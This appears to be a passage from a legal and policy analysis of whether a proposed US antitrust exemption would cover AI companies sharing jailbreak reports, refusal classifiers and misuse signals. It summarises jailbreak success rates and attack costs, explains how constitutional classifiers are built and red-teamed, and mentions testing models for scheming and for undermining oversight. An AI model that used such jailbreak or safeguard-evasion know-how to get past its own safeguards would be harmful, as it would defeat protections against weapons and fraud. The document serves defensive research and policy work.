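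The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, because the automated judge wrongly flagged as unsafe 37.9% of the answers that humans had labeled safe. The averages also don't show that any single jailbreak worked for both weapons and hate. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain ones, so a company that receives a report must test its own model before assuming that it has the flaw.

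Commercial systems often have extra defences against weapons requests. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its experts often needed much less time to find one for other misuse than for biological misuse, even on the same model. It attributes the difference to monitoring models that some companies add for a single category of harm, and says a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Very few people need help growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, whereas a bank's customers ask about suspicious payments every day.

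Newer results show that defences against catastrophic misuse also vary widely between companies. In July 2026 the safety non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The ranking covers only those three kinds of attack, so it can't show whether it is still easier to jailbreak models for fraud.

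The two sets of findings are consistent if a commercial model has one layer of protection against all harms and another against a few catastrophic ones. A jailbreak that gets through both layers will probably work for fraud too, but one that works for fraud may have got through only the general layer, so it is weak evidence of a weapons problem. A company that has tested a jailbreak only on scam prompts would therefore struggle to show that its report relates to a covered risk. To rely on the exemption, it would first have to test the jailbreak on weapons questions, which takes specialists and time, while scammers may already be using it.

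### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Several of the largest developers already exchange jailbreak reports. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes the agreement in some detail.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A vulnerability is a flaw that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality, and the brief gives jailbreaks as an example. Threats involve accessing a model without authorisation or manipulating it. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause "large-scale harm to society", such as helping with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

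The Forum defines capabilities of concern by the size of the harm but vulnerabilities by the flaw itself, so a jailbreak that has only produced harassment could count as a vulnerability. Members may still share few such jailbreaks, because the Forum describes the agreement as deliberately narrow and aimed at the most serious risks of frontier AI.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed activities, which include improving safeguards, evaluating models, detecting threats and doing safety research. Most entries require the use to be for safety or security, but none requires a link to a catastrophic risk. A member could use a jailbreak report to improve its scam filter and comply with the agreement, but that use would not be a covered purpose under the July 2026 bill.

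Some exchanges under the agreement would meet the bill's test much more easily than others. A warning that a new model can help design a nerve agent is almost entirely about a covered risk. Information about hackers trying to steal a model's weights would usually qualify too, especially if the hackers work for a covered nation. It would be harder to show that a jailbreak report qualifies, and membership of the Forum would not prove that it does.

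The agreement would still help a company prove its defence. A written promise to use the material only for safety is some evidence of good faith, and a recipient could base its internal controls on the list of permitted uses. But the list includes uses that are not covered purposes, so members would probably need a second, stricter set of rules for anything they wanted the exemption to protect. The simplest change would be for the sender to name a specific covered risk on each report and the recipient to record which team opened it.

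The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't include the number of reports they exchanged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how much the members use the agreement. Even without those figures, the agreement shows that large competitors were willing to set up a channel for jailbreak reports with no exemption in force. The Forum designed the channel to comply with antitrust law, which supports the view that much of this sharing is already lawful.

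### Case A: one jailbreak for weapons and fraud

Suppose a company tries a new jailbreak on its most capable model, using ten questions about biological weapons and ten requests for scam scripts. It gets usable answers to eight of each. The company sends a competitor the jailbreak and all 20 results. The competitor finds the same flaw in its own model and fixes it for both weapons and fraud.

The report relates to a covered risk because the jailbreak gets a capable model to give real help with a biological weapon. But half the results concern fraud, so the sender would have trouble showing an exclusive purpose.

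The sender's best reply is that the fraud results help the recipient fix the weapons problem. If the jailbreak worked only for weapons, the recipient would first check its weapons classifier. Because it also works for fraud, the fault probably lies in something that affects both kinds of request, such as the model's general refusal training. On that view, the fraud results are part of "analyzing" a covered risk and count towards the permitted purpose.

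This argument is fairly strong for two or three fraud results, which would be enough to show that the flaw is general. Ten would be harder to justify, and a file of 200 scam scripts would look like help with fighting scams. It would help if the email explained why the fraud results were included, for instance by saying that the problem probably isn't in the recipient's weapons filter.

Whether the recipient keeps the exemption depends on how it fixes the jailbreak. If it retrains the model to resist the jailbreak for any request, it would probably keep the exemption, because it is making one change to address a weapons risk and the protection against fraud is an unavoidable side effect.

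But suppose the general repair doesn't fully work. The weapons team updates its classifier, and the fraud team then uses the ten scam results to build a separate scam filter. The fraud team's work is not for a covered purpose. If a court applied the strict purpose test to everything a recipient does with a report, the company would probably lose its exemption because of the separate filter. Even if the court allowed some other use, the company would have to show that its controls were real, which would be difficult if it routinely forwarded such reports to the fraud team.

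Losing the exemption would rarely make either company liable, because two companies probably don't harm competition by each fixing a flaw in its own model. The more likely result is that the sender's lawyer deletes the fraud results before the report goes out. The recipient would then know only that the jailbreak works for weapons and might strengthen only its weapons classifier, so scammers could still use the same flaw.

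### Findings, scores and plans

Red-teaming can produce many such reports at once, along with scores and decisions about what to do next, so a joint exercise raises the same problem of purpose on a larger scale. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. OpenAI tested for jailbreaks and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but also for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. Anthropic tested for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, as well as help with misuse and behaviour that could undermine human oversight.

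The July 2026 bill would treat the parts of that exercise differently. Tests for scheming or for undermining oversight could relate to the entry on loss of control. Jailbreak tests would qualify if they concerned weapons or another covered risk. Ordinary hallucination and sycophancy are not on the list, even though better results might benefit users. If a court treated the whole exercise as one action, the hallucination and sycophancy tests could easily be too large a part of it to ignore.

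When companies exchange raw findings afterwards, they share the prompts a tester used and the answers the model gave. Engineers need these to reproduce and fix a flaw. The findings can be dangerous if misused, but they reveal little about prices, customers or business strategy.

Scores for each category of harm are more useful to a competitor. A company that learned of a rival's poor fraud score could mention it to a bank choosing between the two. It might also find that its own poor score was no worse than anyone else's and put off improving it, which could weaken competition over the quality of safeguards. If the companies publish the scores, customers can at least use them too.

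Maple and colleagues show how a joint project can release some of this information and withhold the rest. They published an overall grade for each model and average results for each category of harm. They withheld each model's score in each category and the jailbreak prompts because of concerns about misuse and measurement error, not antitrust law. They expect never to publish more than an average across all models for weapons, but they plan to release more detail on child sexual exploitation because child-safety experts said it would help. Two companies worried about antitrust could use a similar arrangement and have an outside body hold the detailed scores.

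Plans are the most commercially sensitive information companies might share. Telling a competitor that a jailbreak will be fixed by Friday lets it know when it can safely discuss the flaw in public. But if a company says it will hold back its next model until March, the competitor learns when it will face a new product and may delay its own.

The bill's exclusions for information exchanges mention prices and costs but not release dates. A company could therefore argue that the exemption covers sharing a release date if the date relates to a covered risk and the company shares it only to address that risk. But a court might infer from an exchange of dates that the companies had agreed to wait for each other, and the bill protects such an agreement only if they notify the Justice Department in advance. A careful company would share the date of a fix but not the release date, and would send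 the notice if it wanted to coordinate a delay.

### Case B: a joint test of twelve harm categories

Suppose two companies agree to test each other's released models on AILuminate's twelve categories of harm, with 24 prompts for each category. They run 288 prompts in total, of which 24 concern weapons. They exchange the unsafe answers and the scores for each category.

The sponsors clearly want to encourage joint testing. The one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office says legal uncertainty discourages collaboration on "threat assessments, testing, or safeguards". But about 92% of these prompts fall outside the weapons category. A few of those might qualify, for instance if the prompts on non-violent crime included serious hacking, but not enough to change the conclusion. If the relevant action is the joint test, it almost certainly does not qualify for the exemption.

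Counting prompts may understate how much of the work concerns weapons, because experts have to check the weapons answers carefully. Suppose each weapons prompt takes ten hours of staff time and each of the other 264 takes 15 minutes. The companies would spend 240 hours on weapons and 66 hours, or about 22% of the total, on everything else. That is much better for the companies, but a court would probably still consider more than a fifth of the work substantial.

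The companies could also argue that they need the other categories for comparison. The MLCommons results give this argument some support, because the jailbreak figures for weapons and other harms are similar. This suggests a general weakness, which the weapons figure alone wouldn't show. A weapons test might reasonably include a small set of prompts about fraud or hate as a control, but it wouldn't need eleven control categories of equal size, each with its own score. Separate scores suggest that the companies wanted to know about each harm for its own sake.

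In Case A the companies can argue that the fraud results help them understand a particular flaw. In Case B they chose to test for defamation, privacy violations and self-harm before they had found any flaw, so they can't easily present those tests as part of a weapons investigation. A company that cared mainly about the exemption would test only for weapons.

Even without the exemption, a joint test of this kind would probably be lawful if the companies kept prices and release plans out of it. The MLCommons benchmark lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. A private exchange between two close competitors would carry more risk than this benchmark, whose organisers publish their methods and main results and test models that anyone can download. The risk would rise further if the companies tested unreleased models, because the results could reveal what each was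 about to launch. It would also rise if they agreed on a minimum score and promised not to compete beyond it.

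## Refusal classifiers and misuse detection

A company that learns of a jailbreak has to block it, which a refusal classifier can do, and find out who has been using it, which is the purpose of misuse detection. Under the July 2026 bill, companies could probably share a classifier for chemical weapons with little legal doubt, because it detects almost nothing else. It is less clear whether the bill covers sharing the method for training that classifier, since the method would also work for scams. Coverage is even less clear for signals about suspicious accounts, because companies often want to share them before they know what the accounts are for.

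### How to make a constitutional classifier

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its constitutional classifiers, which block help with weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. Sharma and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. **Write the rules.** One list describes forbidden content and another describes allowed content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products.
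2. **Generate examples.** A language model without safety training writes requests on the listed topics, and then writes answers to them. The researchers also have models translate and reword the examples and add known jailbreaks, so that the same request appears in many forms.
3. **Train the classifiers.** The researchers train two language models on the labelled examples. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the main model's answer as it appears, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful.
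4. **Set a threshold.** The classifiers only produce scores, so the company must choose the score at which to block.
5. **Screen live exchanges.** If a score passes the threshold, the system blocks the request or stops the answer partway through.

To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding the limits they had chosen for blocking harmless requests. On one collection of real conversations, for example, they allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point.

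### Refusals, computing costs and red-teaming

An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours trying to get the first version to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their reports contained answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the system also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it far too strict to sell.

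Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version of the classifiers with a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, the protected model refused about 19 more than the unprotected model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

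In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a system that needs much less computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system refused 0.05% of requests.

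| | First 2025 version | Improved 2025 version | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical weapons only | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Refusals of real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Human red-teaming | Over 3,000 hours | None, only automated tests | 1,736 hours |
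| Best attack | Did not answer all ten questions | Not applicable | Did not answer all eight questions |

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the January 2026 system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions. No attack got answers to all eight with detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

Most of the fall from 0.38 points to 0.05% came from something other than the new design, since the same paper gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for a system with the older design. The larger gain was in efficiency, because the new system needed only 3.5% as much extra computation as that older one.

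The results also have limits that matter for sharing. The red-teamers asked only about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so the results don't show how well a fraud classifier would work. False refusals also affect scientists more than other users. The improved 2025 version wrongly blocked 26% of the questions in a difficult chemistry test, though only 1.5% in an easier one, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a full classifier did. Experts outside the bounty programme also broke an intermediate version of the 2026 system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

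### The method, the trained classifier and the threshold

When Sharma and colleagues switched to a chemical-weapons constitution, they kept the same basic method but produced a different classifier and chose new thresholds. A company could share the method, the classifier or the thresholds without sharing the other two, and the bill would not treat all three alike.

Developers can apply the method to any harm they can describe in writing. A company that replaced the chemical-weapons rules with rules about scams would get a scam classifier, though it might be less accurate. A bank's genuine fraud warning and a scammer's imitation can be almost identical, whereas few innocent people ask how to disperse a nerve agent. By September 2026, Anthropic had also launched classifiers for high-yield explosives, which the bill's weapons entry probably leaves out, and for distillation, the sponsors' main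 concern, though it may not have trained them in the same way.

The trained classifier is much narrower. Sharma and colleagues trained it to catch harmful requests related to chemical weapons, but not others, such as planning a bank robbery. Their list of allowed content includes creating a phishing scam, creating a cryptocurrency scam and planning a school shooting. Anthropic doesn't want its models to help with any of these, but it relies on other safeguards to prevent that. Including these examples in training teaches the classifier not to flag harmful content outside its scope, and it became less accurate when the researchers left such examples out.

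The classifier stops a little ordinary misuse by accident. It blocks attempts at encoded conversations, whatever the subject, so it would catch a scammer who tried one. Stopping such misuse seems clearly an insubstantial other purpose, if it counts as a purpose at all.

A trained chemical-weapons classifier is therefore the easiest of the three to share legally, but it may be the hardest commercially. Anthropic built its classifiers from its own Claude models, which it is unlikely to want to give to a competitor. The 2026 probe would be useless to a competitor anyway, because it reads the internal workings of one Claude model. The written rules and training examples are more practical to share. They concern the same narrow harm, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the examples can also train other types of safeguard.

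The threshold is a product decision. Lowering it stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students. A company that sells to laboratories might reasonably choose a different threshold from one that sells to call centres. A competitor could use the rules, examples and method without knowing anyone else's threshold, since it would have to set one that suited its own classifier and customers. If two companies agreed on a common threshold, they would be doing more than exchanging assistance, and they might stop competing over how often their products refuse. They would probably need to notify the Justice Department of such an agreement, as they would of a promise to run the same classifier.

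### Separating refusals inside a model

A company can build a classifier for one harm because the classifier is separate from the main model. The main model's refusals are harder to separate by harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined how three small open models refuse eleven kinds of request. Some were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or actually harmless.

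For most categories, the researchers compared at least 32 requests that the model should refuse with the same number of harmless ones. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered, averaged it for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, called a "direction", roughly describes how the model's internal state differs when it should refuse that kind of request.

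The eleven directions were clearly different. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0. But strengthening any one direction made the model refuse far more requests of every kind. In one model, strengthening the hate-speech direction led it to refuse all 100 harmful test requests and all 100 harmless ones. Strengthening the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities led to 98 and 97 refusals, respectively. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusal, for instance from a moral objection to a statement that the task was impossible.

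The researchers then broke the internal activity of two of the models into smaller features. They found a small core that recurred across the categories, and many more features that appeared in only one or a few. Some of the specialised features related to particular subjects, such as legal disclaimers, and others to particular styles of refusal.

If larger models work the same way, a company that trains its model to refuse more weapons requests will probably change how it responds to other requests too. Two companies working together on general refusal training could then argue that better protection against fraud was an unavoidable side effect and not a second purpose. The argument would be weaker for classifiers, because a company can aim them at weapons alone.

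Sharma and colleagues got worse results when they built their chemical-weapons classifier from a model that already had general safety training. They suspect that such a model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, which makes a narrower rule harder to learn.

The evidence from Joad and colleagues is fairly limited for this purpose. None of their eleven categories covers weapons alone, so they did not directly compare weapons with fraud. Their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they make no claim about models with 70 billion or more.

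### Case C: a shared method for training classifiers

Suppose Company A has built a good chemical-weapons classifier. It gives Company B the training code and the chemical-weapons rules, and lends B an engineer for two weeks. B then trains its own classifier. Six months later, B's fraud team copies the code, writes rules about scams and trains a scam filter.

A would probably keep its exemption. The code, the rules and the engineer all count as assistance, and the package relates to a covered risk because it came with rules on chemical weapons. The bill limits the purpose of A's action, and a tool can have uses that played no part in the decision to share it. A plaintiff could point out that the code is just as useful against scams, but the rules mention scams only in the list of content to let through.

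This makes A safer than the company in Case A that sent ten scam results along with a jailbreak, even though training code would do far more to stop scams than the ten results would. The outcome is a little odd, but it follows from a test based on purpose.

A could still lose the exemption through carelessness. If it sent the code without rules for any particular harm, a plaintiff could argue that the code did not relate to a covered risk. If A's internal messages described the project as "a filter for whatever the other side needs", A would struggle to prove an exclusive purpose.

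B has a bigger problem. The exemption is meant to encourage work like its chemical-weapons classifier, but the scam filter wasn't a side effect of that work, because B's fraud team had to write new rules, generate new examples and train again. B would probably lose its exemption under the strict reading of the purpose test. Even under the looser reading, the fraud team's ability to copy the code suggests that B had no reasonable controls.

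B could let only its weapons team open the code, but it can't restrict what its engineers learned from A's engineer in the same way. A court would probably not expect B to keep those engineers off fraud work for the rest of their careers, but a nervous lawyer might keep them off it for a year or two. B's fraud team would then have to work out for itself something that its colleagues already know.

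A could avoid the problem by publishing the method on its own, since that involves no agreement with a competitor. Anthropic has published most of its method, and any company's fraud team can use it, but Sharma and colleagues left out some details to keep their system secure. The exemption matters most for details like these, which companies can share with each other but not with everyone.

The exchange would probably be lawful even without the exemption. A and B would each write their own rules, set their own thresholds and sell their own products, so the exchange seems unlikely to harm competition. The antitrust risk would be greater if A gave B the code only on condition that B matched A's refusal rate.

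### How companies detect misuse

A classifier usually judges one exchange, but some misuse looks innocent until someone examines the whole account, so companies also have investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual process. Staff notice suspicious activity through automated tools, outside partners or public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user was. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards.

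A dating-app fraud shows why a classifier isn't enough to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting after they used up a quota. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. Anthropic found the fraud only by looking at the operation as a whole.

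Companies can share three main kinds of information from such investigations:

- **Account signals** show how someone gets access. They include disposable email addresses, payment cards, and the proxy servers that hide a user's location.
- **Behaviour patterns** show how someone uses the model. A group might split a project across many sessions, for example, or switch to new accounts whenever the company bans the old ones.
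- **Campaign reports** describe a whole operation after an investigation, often with web domains, app names and other details that help outsiders recognise it.

The companies already share all three, including for ordinary harms. Anthropic sent details of the dating apps to the other AI developers whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that were helping a romance scam based in Cambodia and passed its findings to other companies. Meta then investigated the scam on its own services. A lead from Meta's WhatsApp later prompted the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

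Published reports can also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits a public report by Anthropic with helping OpenAI link an influence operation to a group whose accounts it had disrupted the year before. Publishing such reports needs no exemption, but companies usually publish long after they first notice a suspicious account. Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, covers activity going back to December 2025.

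These reports show that sharing is possible and sometimes useful. They are weaker evidence of how well detection works overall, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

### Why the harm is often unknown at first

Account signals usually show how someone reached a model before they show why. In one of Anthropic's cases, someone had created an account with a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. This was suspicious but had many possible explanations. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that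 includes smallpox.

Even then, Anthropic could not be sure that the research was dangerous. The application was for research on how to weaken a virus, which could help with vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. It found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

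Scam groups rarely keep to one type of scam, according to OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that scam groups and other malicious users may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. One company might see only the translation of some friendly messages, while another sees the request for a fake investment website.

Companies can share a signal without proof, since even a false alarm can qualify for the exemption, but they need to be looking for a covered risk. An analyst who thinks "these accounts look wrong, and somebody else should check" has a good reason to send a warning, but that reason doesn't clearly meet the exclusive-purpose test.

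Efforts to stop distillation offer one way around this. Chinese AI developers have used large networks of proxies and fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and the dating-app studio also relied on proxy services in China. A company could share a list of proxies to stop distillation by an entity that the Chinese government controls, which is close to the bill's main purpose. Any company that blocked those proxies would also block the scammers who used them.

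This would work only if the sender really was concerned about that kind of distillation. A private dating-app studio doesn't qualify merely because it is in China.

### Case D: accounts that run scams and ask about pathogens

Suppose Company A finds 40 accounts that use the same proxies and similar email addresses. Over two weeks, the accounts send 30,000 messages, nearly all for romance scams. But three also ask 12 questions between them about making a pathogen spread more easily. A can't tell whether one group controls all 40 accounts or a reseller sold them to different people. It sends Company B the proxies, the email pattern and a short note about the scams and the pathogen questions. B finds 25 matching accounts on its own service.

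The warning relates to a covered risk if the questions were serious and A's model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. A's purpose is harder to prove because only 12 of the 30,000 messages concern pathogens, which a plaintiff would certainly mention. But A sent B the proxies and email pattern needed to find the accounts, not the messages themselves, and B needs that same information whether it is looking for a scammer or for someone who wants to make a weapon.

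A's belief about who controls the accounts could decide the case. If A honestly suspects a single group, the 37 scam accounts may help B identify the people who asked about pathogens, so information about them serves the covered purpose. If A knows it is dealing with a reseller, the 37 accounts may belong to unrelated people. Most of the warning then probably concerns fraud, and A should send only what would help B identify the people behind the other three.

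The order of events also matters. Suppose A notices the scams on Monday and warns B that day, and B discovers the pathogen questions on Thursday. The exemption probably does not cover A's warning, because it was about fraud when A sent it, even though it led B to a possible weapons risk. The exemption probably would cover B's reply on Thursday. The companies would therefore have the least protection at the start, when neither knew much and a warning was most useful.

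An automatic feed would be even harder to protect under the exemption. If the companies sent each other every suspicious proxy each night, most of the entries would probably concern scams, spam and resale, and nobody would have considered whether an entry related to a covered risk before sending it. The companies might still catch more dangerous users this way than with occasional emails.

B also has to be careful how it uses the warning. If it bans an account that has asked about pathogens, it also stops that person's scams as an unavoidable side effect. But if it bans 22 accounts that have only run scams, it is using A's warning against fraud. On the strict reading of the bill, B could lose its exemption for those bans, even though almost everyone would want B to make them. B would be somewhat safer if its biosecurity team handled the warning and its fraud team found the scam accounts independently,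 though that could leave the scams running for longer.

Neither company should promise to ban everyone on the list. Some people who use a reseller are ordinary scientists or programmers in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. If A and B agreed in advance to refuse all of them, the agreement could fall under the bill's boycott exclusion. A should send the signal and let B decide for itself.

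As in the other cases, A and B would probably be acting lawfully even without the exemption, and companies already exchange warnings about scams. The practical danger is delay, because A's lawyer may ask the biosecurity team to confirm the pathogen risk before the warning goes out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days. If A's review takes a week, the 40 accounts may be abandoned by the time B starts looking for them.

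## Tests that turn on the purpose of the cooperation

The July 2026 bill requires that addressing a covered risk be the "exclusive" purpose of the cooperation. If Congress required only that it be the "primary" purpose, or "a significant" one, the exemption would protect much more dual-purpose cooperation, such as warnings that concern both weapons and scams. A court would still have to decide whose purpose counts, when to judge it and how to measure it, and those decisions can matter more than which word Congress chooses.

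There are six main options. No law assigns percentages to purposes, but rough shares make the differences easier to see:

| Test | What the company must show | Rough share of the purpose that must concern a covered risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | It had no other purpose | All |
| Exclusive purpose (the bill) | Other purposes were at most an insubstantial part | Nearly all |
| The primary purpose | No other purpose was as important | The largest share |
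| A primary purpose | This was one of the main purposes, perhaps equal to another | About as large as any other |
| A significant purpose | This purpose was real and more than trivial | Possibly well under half |
| Any good-faith purpose | It honestly had this purpose, among others | Anything above zero |

Courts and Congress have used most of these tests in other areas of law, where they also had to deal with mixed purposes.

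### "Solely" in the Year 2000 exemption

The strictest wording comes from an earlier antitrust exemption, in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). In the 1990s, many computer systems could not handle dates after 1999 and would read 2000 as 1900. The U.S. Congress found that companies were withholding information about the problem because they feared lawsuits. The Act therefore exempted conduct "solely for the purpose of and limited to" correcting or avoiding these failures, or sharing information that would help. The exemption did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, divide a market or fix prices or output. Courts had to interpret it narrowly, and it applied only to conduct before 14 July 2001.

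The word "solely" was easier to satisfy than it looks, because Congress defined the purpose by the type of fault and set no minimum level of harm. Repairs to a power station's control system and a video shop's late-fee program could both qualify. Two companies that shared a fix for both had the single purpose of making computers read dates correctly.

The strictness of a purpose test depends on how broadly the law describes the purpose. A report on the role-playing preamble that unlocks both weapon advice and a bank-fraud script has two purposes under the July 2026 bill only because the bill separates jailbreaks by the harm they could lead to. If Congress instead exempted work "solely" to correct vulnerabilities in AI models, the report would probably pass, even though "solely" is stricter than "exclusive".

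The 1998 Act is the closest precedent in subject matter, since it let competitors exchange technical information to fix the Year 2000 date problem. It is less useful as a guide to cooperation with mixed purposes, because date repairs rarely had a second purpose. The date problem was also temporary, so Congress could end the exemption in less than three years, whereas nobody expects jailbreaks to stop on a known date.

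### "Exclusively" in charity law

The bill's definition of "exclusive purpose" is closest to the tax rules for charities. Under the Internal Revenue Service's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a charity must operate "exclusively" for purposes such as education or relief of the poor. "Exclusively" is looser here than "solely", because a charity meets the test if it engages "primarily" in activities that accomplish those purposes, but not if "more than an insubstantial part of its activities" serves other purposes.

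A test that requires an exclusive purpose is strict. The Better Business Bureau of Washington, D.C., warned the public about swindlers, taught consumers to buy intelligently and urged merchants to advertise honestly. It claimed an exemption from social security taxes on the ground that it was devoted exclusively to education. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a single non-educational purpose, "if substantial in nature, will destroy the exemption", however many educational purposes the organisation also has. The Court found that an important aim of the Bureau, perhaps its main one, was to promote a profitable business community. It called the Bureau's efforts against dishonest practices "highly commendable" but denied the exemption.

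A plaintiff could use this decision against a company that shared both scam and weapons results. If addressing fraud was a substantial purpose of the sharing, adding more weapons results would not change that.

The company's best reply also comes from charity law. Under the Internal Revenue Service's rule, an activity counts towards an exempt purpose if it is "in furtherance of" that purpose. This supports the sender's argument in Case A that a few scam results can help a competitor diagnose a weapons flaw. The company could probably combine several covered purposes too, since a charity may pursue more than one exempt purpose. A report on both biological weapons and attacks on power grids would then have no "other" purpose.

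An example in the rule suggests a limit to this reply. An art museum promotes the arts by exhibiting promising local artists, but it also sells their work and gives them 90% of the price. The museum fails the test because the artists' direct benefits are substantial and "more than incidental". By analogy, work that greatly reduced fraud might lose the exemption even if it also reduced a weapons risk. The analogy is not exact, because the example concerns a separate ban on serving private interests, and people who avoid being scammed are members of the public.

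Two other differences make the bill harder on companies than the tax rule is on charities. The tax authorities look at everything an organisation does, so a charity with hundreds of activities can keep its exemption despite one that doesn't fit its purpose, whereas the "relevant action" under the bill might be a single email. A charity also describes its planned activities when it applies for its exemption, and the authorities decide whether it qualifies. The bill has no such procedure, so a company that sends a jailbreak report would find out whether it was exempt only if somebody sued.

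### "Primary" in disputes over legal advice

Courts deal with mixed purposes when they apply attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. Company lawyers often give legal and business advice in the same email. Courts have used three tests for such emails, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The Purpose, A Purpose?* (2021). Under the loosest, an email is privileged if the company wrote it "because of" expected litigation. Under the second, legal advice must be "a" primary purpose of the email, and under the strictest it must be "the" primary purpose.

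The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) adopted the middle test. Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor KBR, alleged that the company had defrauded the US government by inflating costs and accepting kickbacks in wartime Iraq. He asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. A district judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that the company had investigated to comply with defence regulations rather than to get legal advice.

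The D.C. Circuit vacated the order. It thought the judge had in effect applied a sole-purpose test, which would remove the privilege from many communications that courts had always protected. It also called looking for one main purpose where two overlap "an inherently impossible task". Instead, it asked whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. So in this area of law, "a primary purpose" and "a significant purpose" mean the same thing.

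In *In re Grand Jury* (2022), first issued in September 2021, the Ninth Circuit applied the stricter test, "the primary purpose". A company and a law firm had withheld documents from a grand jury, and the trial judge found that the documents were mainly about tax advice that did not count as legal advice. The appeals court upheld the order to produce them. It saw merit in the looser test but left open whether to adopt it, because it thought the choice would change the result only in "truly close cases", such as those where the legal and non-legal purposes are equally significant. Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021) notes in an update that the Supreme Court heard argument in the case in January 2023. The Court dismissed the case later that month without ruling on the merits.

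Close cases are probably more common with jailbreaks than with tax returns. A researcher who finds a general jailbreak wants it fixed because it gets past almost every safeguard. The researcher may never have thought about whether weapons or fraud mattered more, and could only guess if a lawyer asked a year later. The choice between "a" and "the" would therefore matter more for AI companies than the Ninth Circuit expected it to for privilege.

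The comparison is limited because privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. Barko lost access to KBR's files but could still investigate the alleged fraud and sue. An antitrust exemption would defeat the antitrust claim itself, so a court has more reason to read it strictly. But the D.C. Circuit relied on an older Supreme Court warning that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The warning applies at least as well to an exemption whose main benefit is to let lawyers approve an email quickly.

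### "Significant" in foreign-intelligence surveillance

Congress has previously loosened a purpose test after the stricter version discouraged cooperation between investigators. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allows a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected spies and terrorists. Originally, a senior official had to certify that "the purpose" of a wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. Several courts took this to mean the *primary* purpose, which meant prosecutors could not use intelligence wiretaps mainly to build criminal cases.

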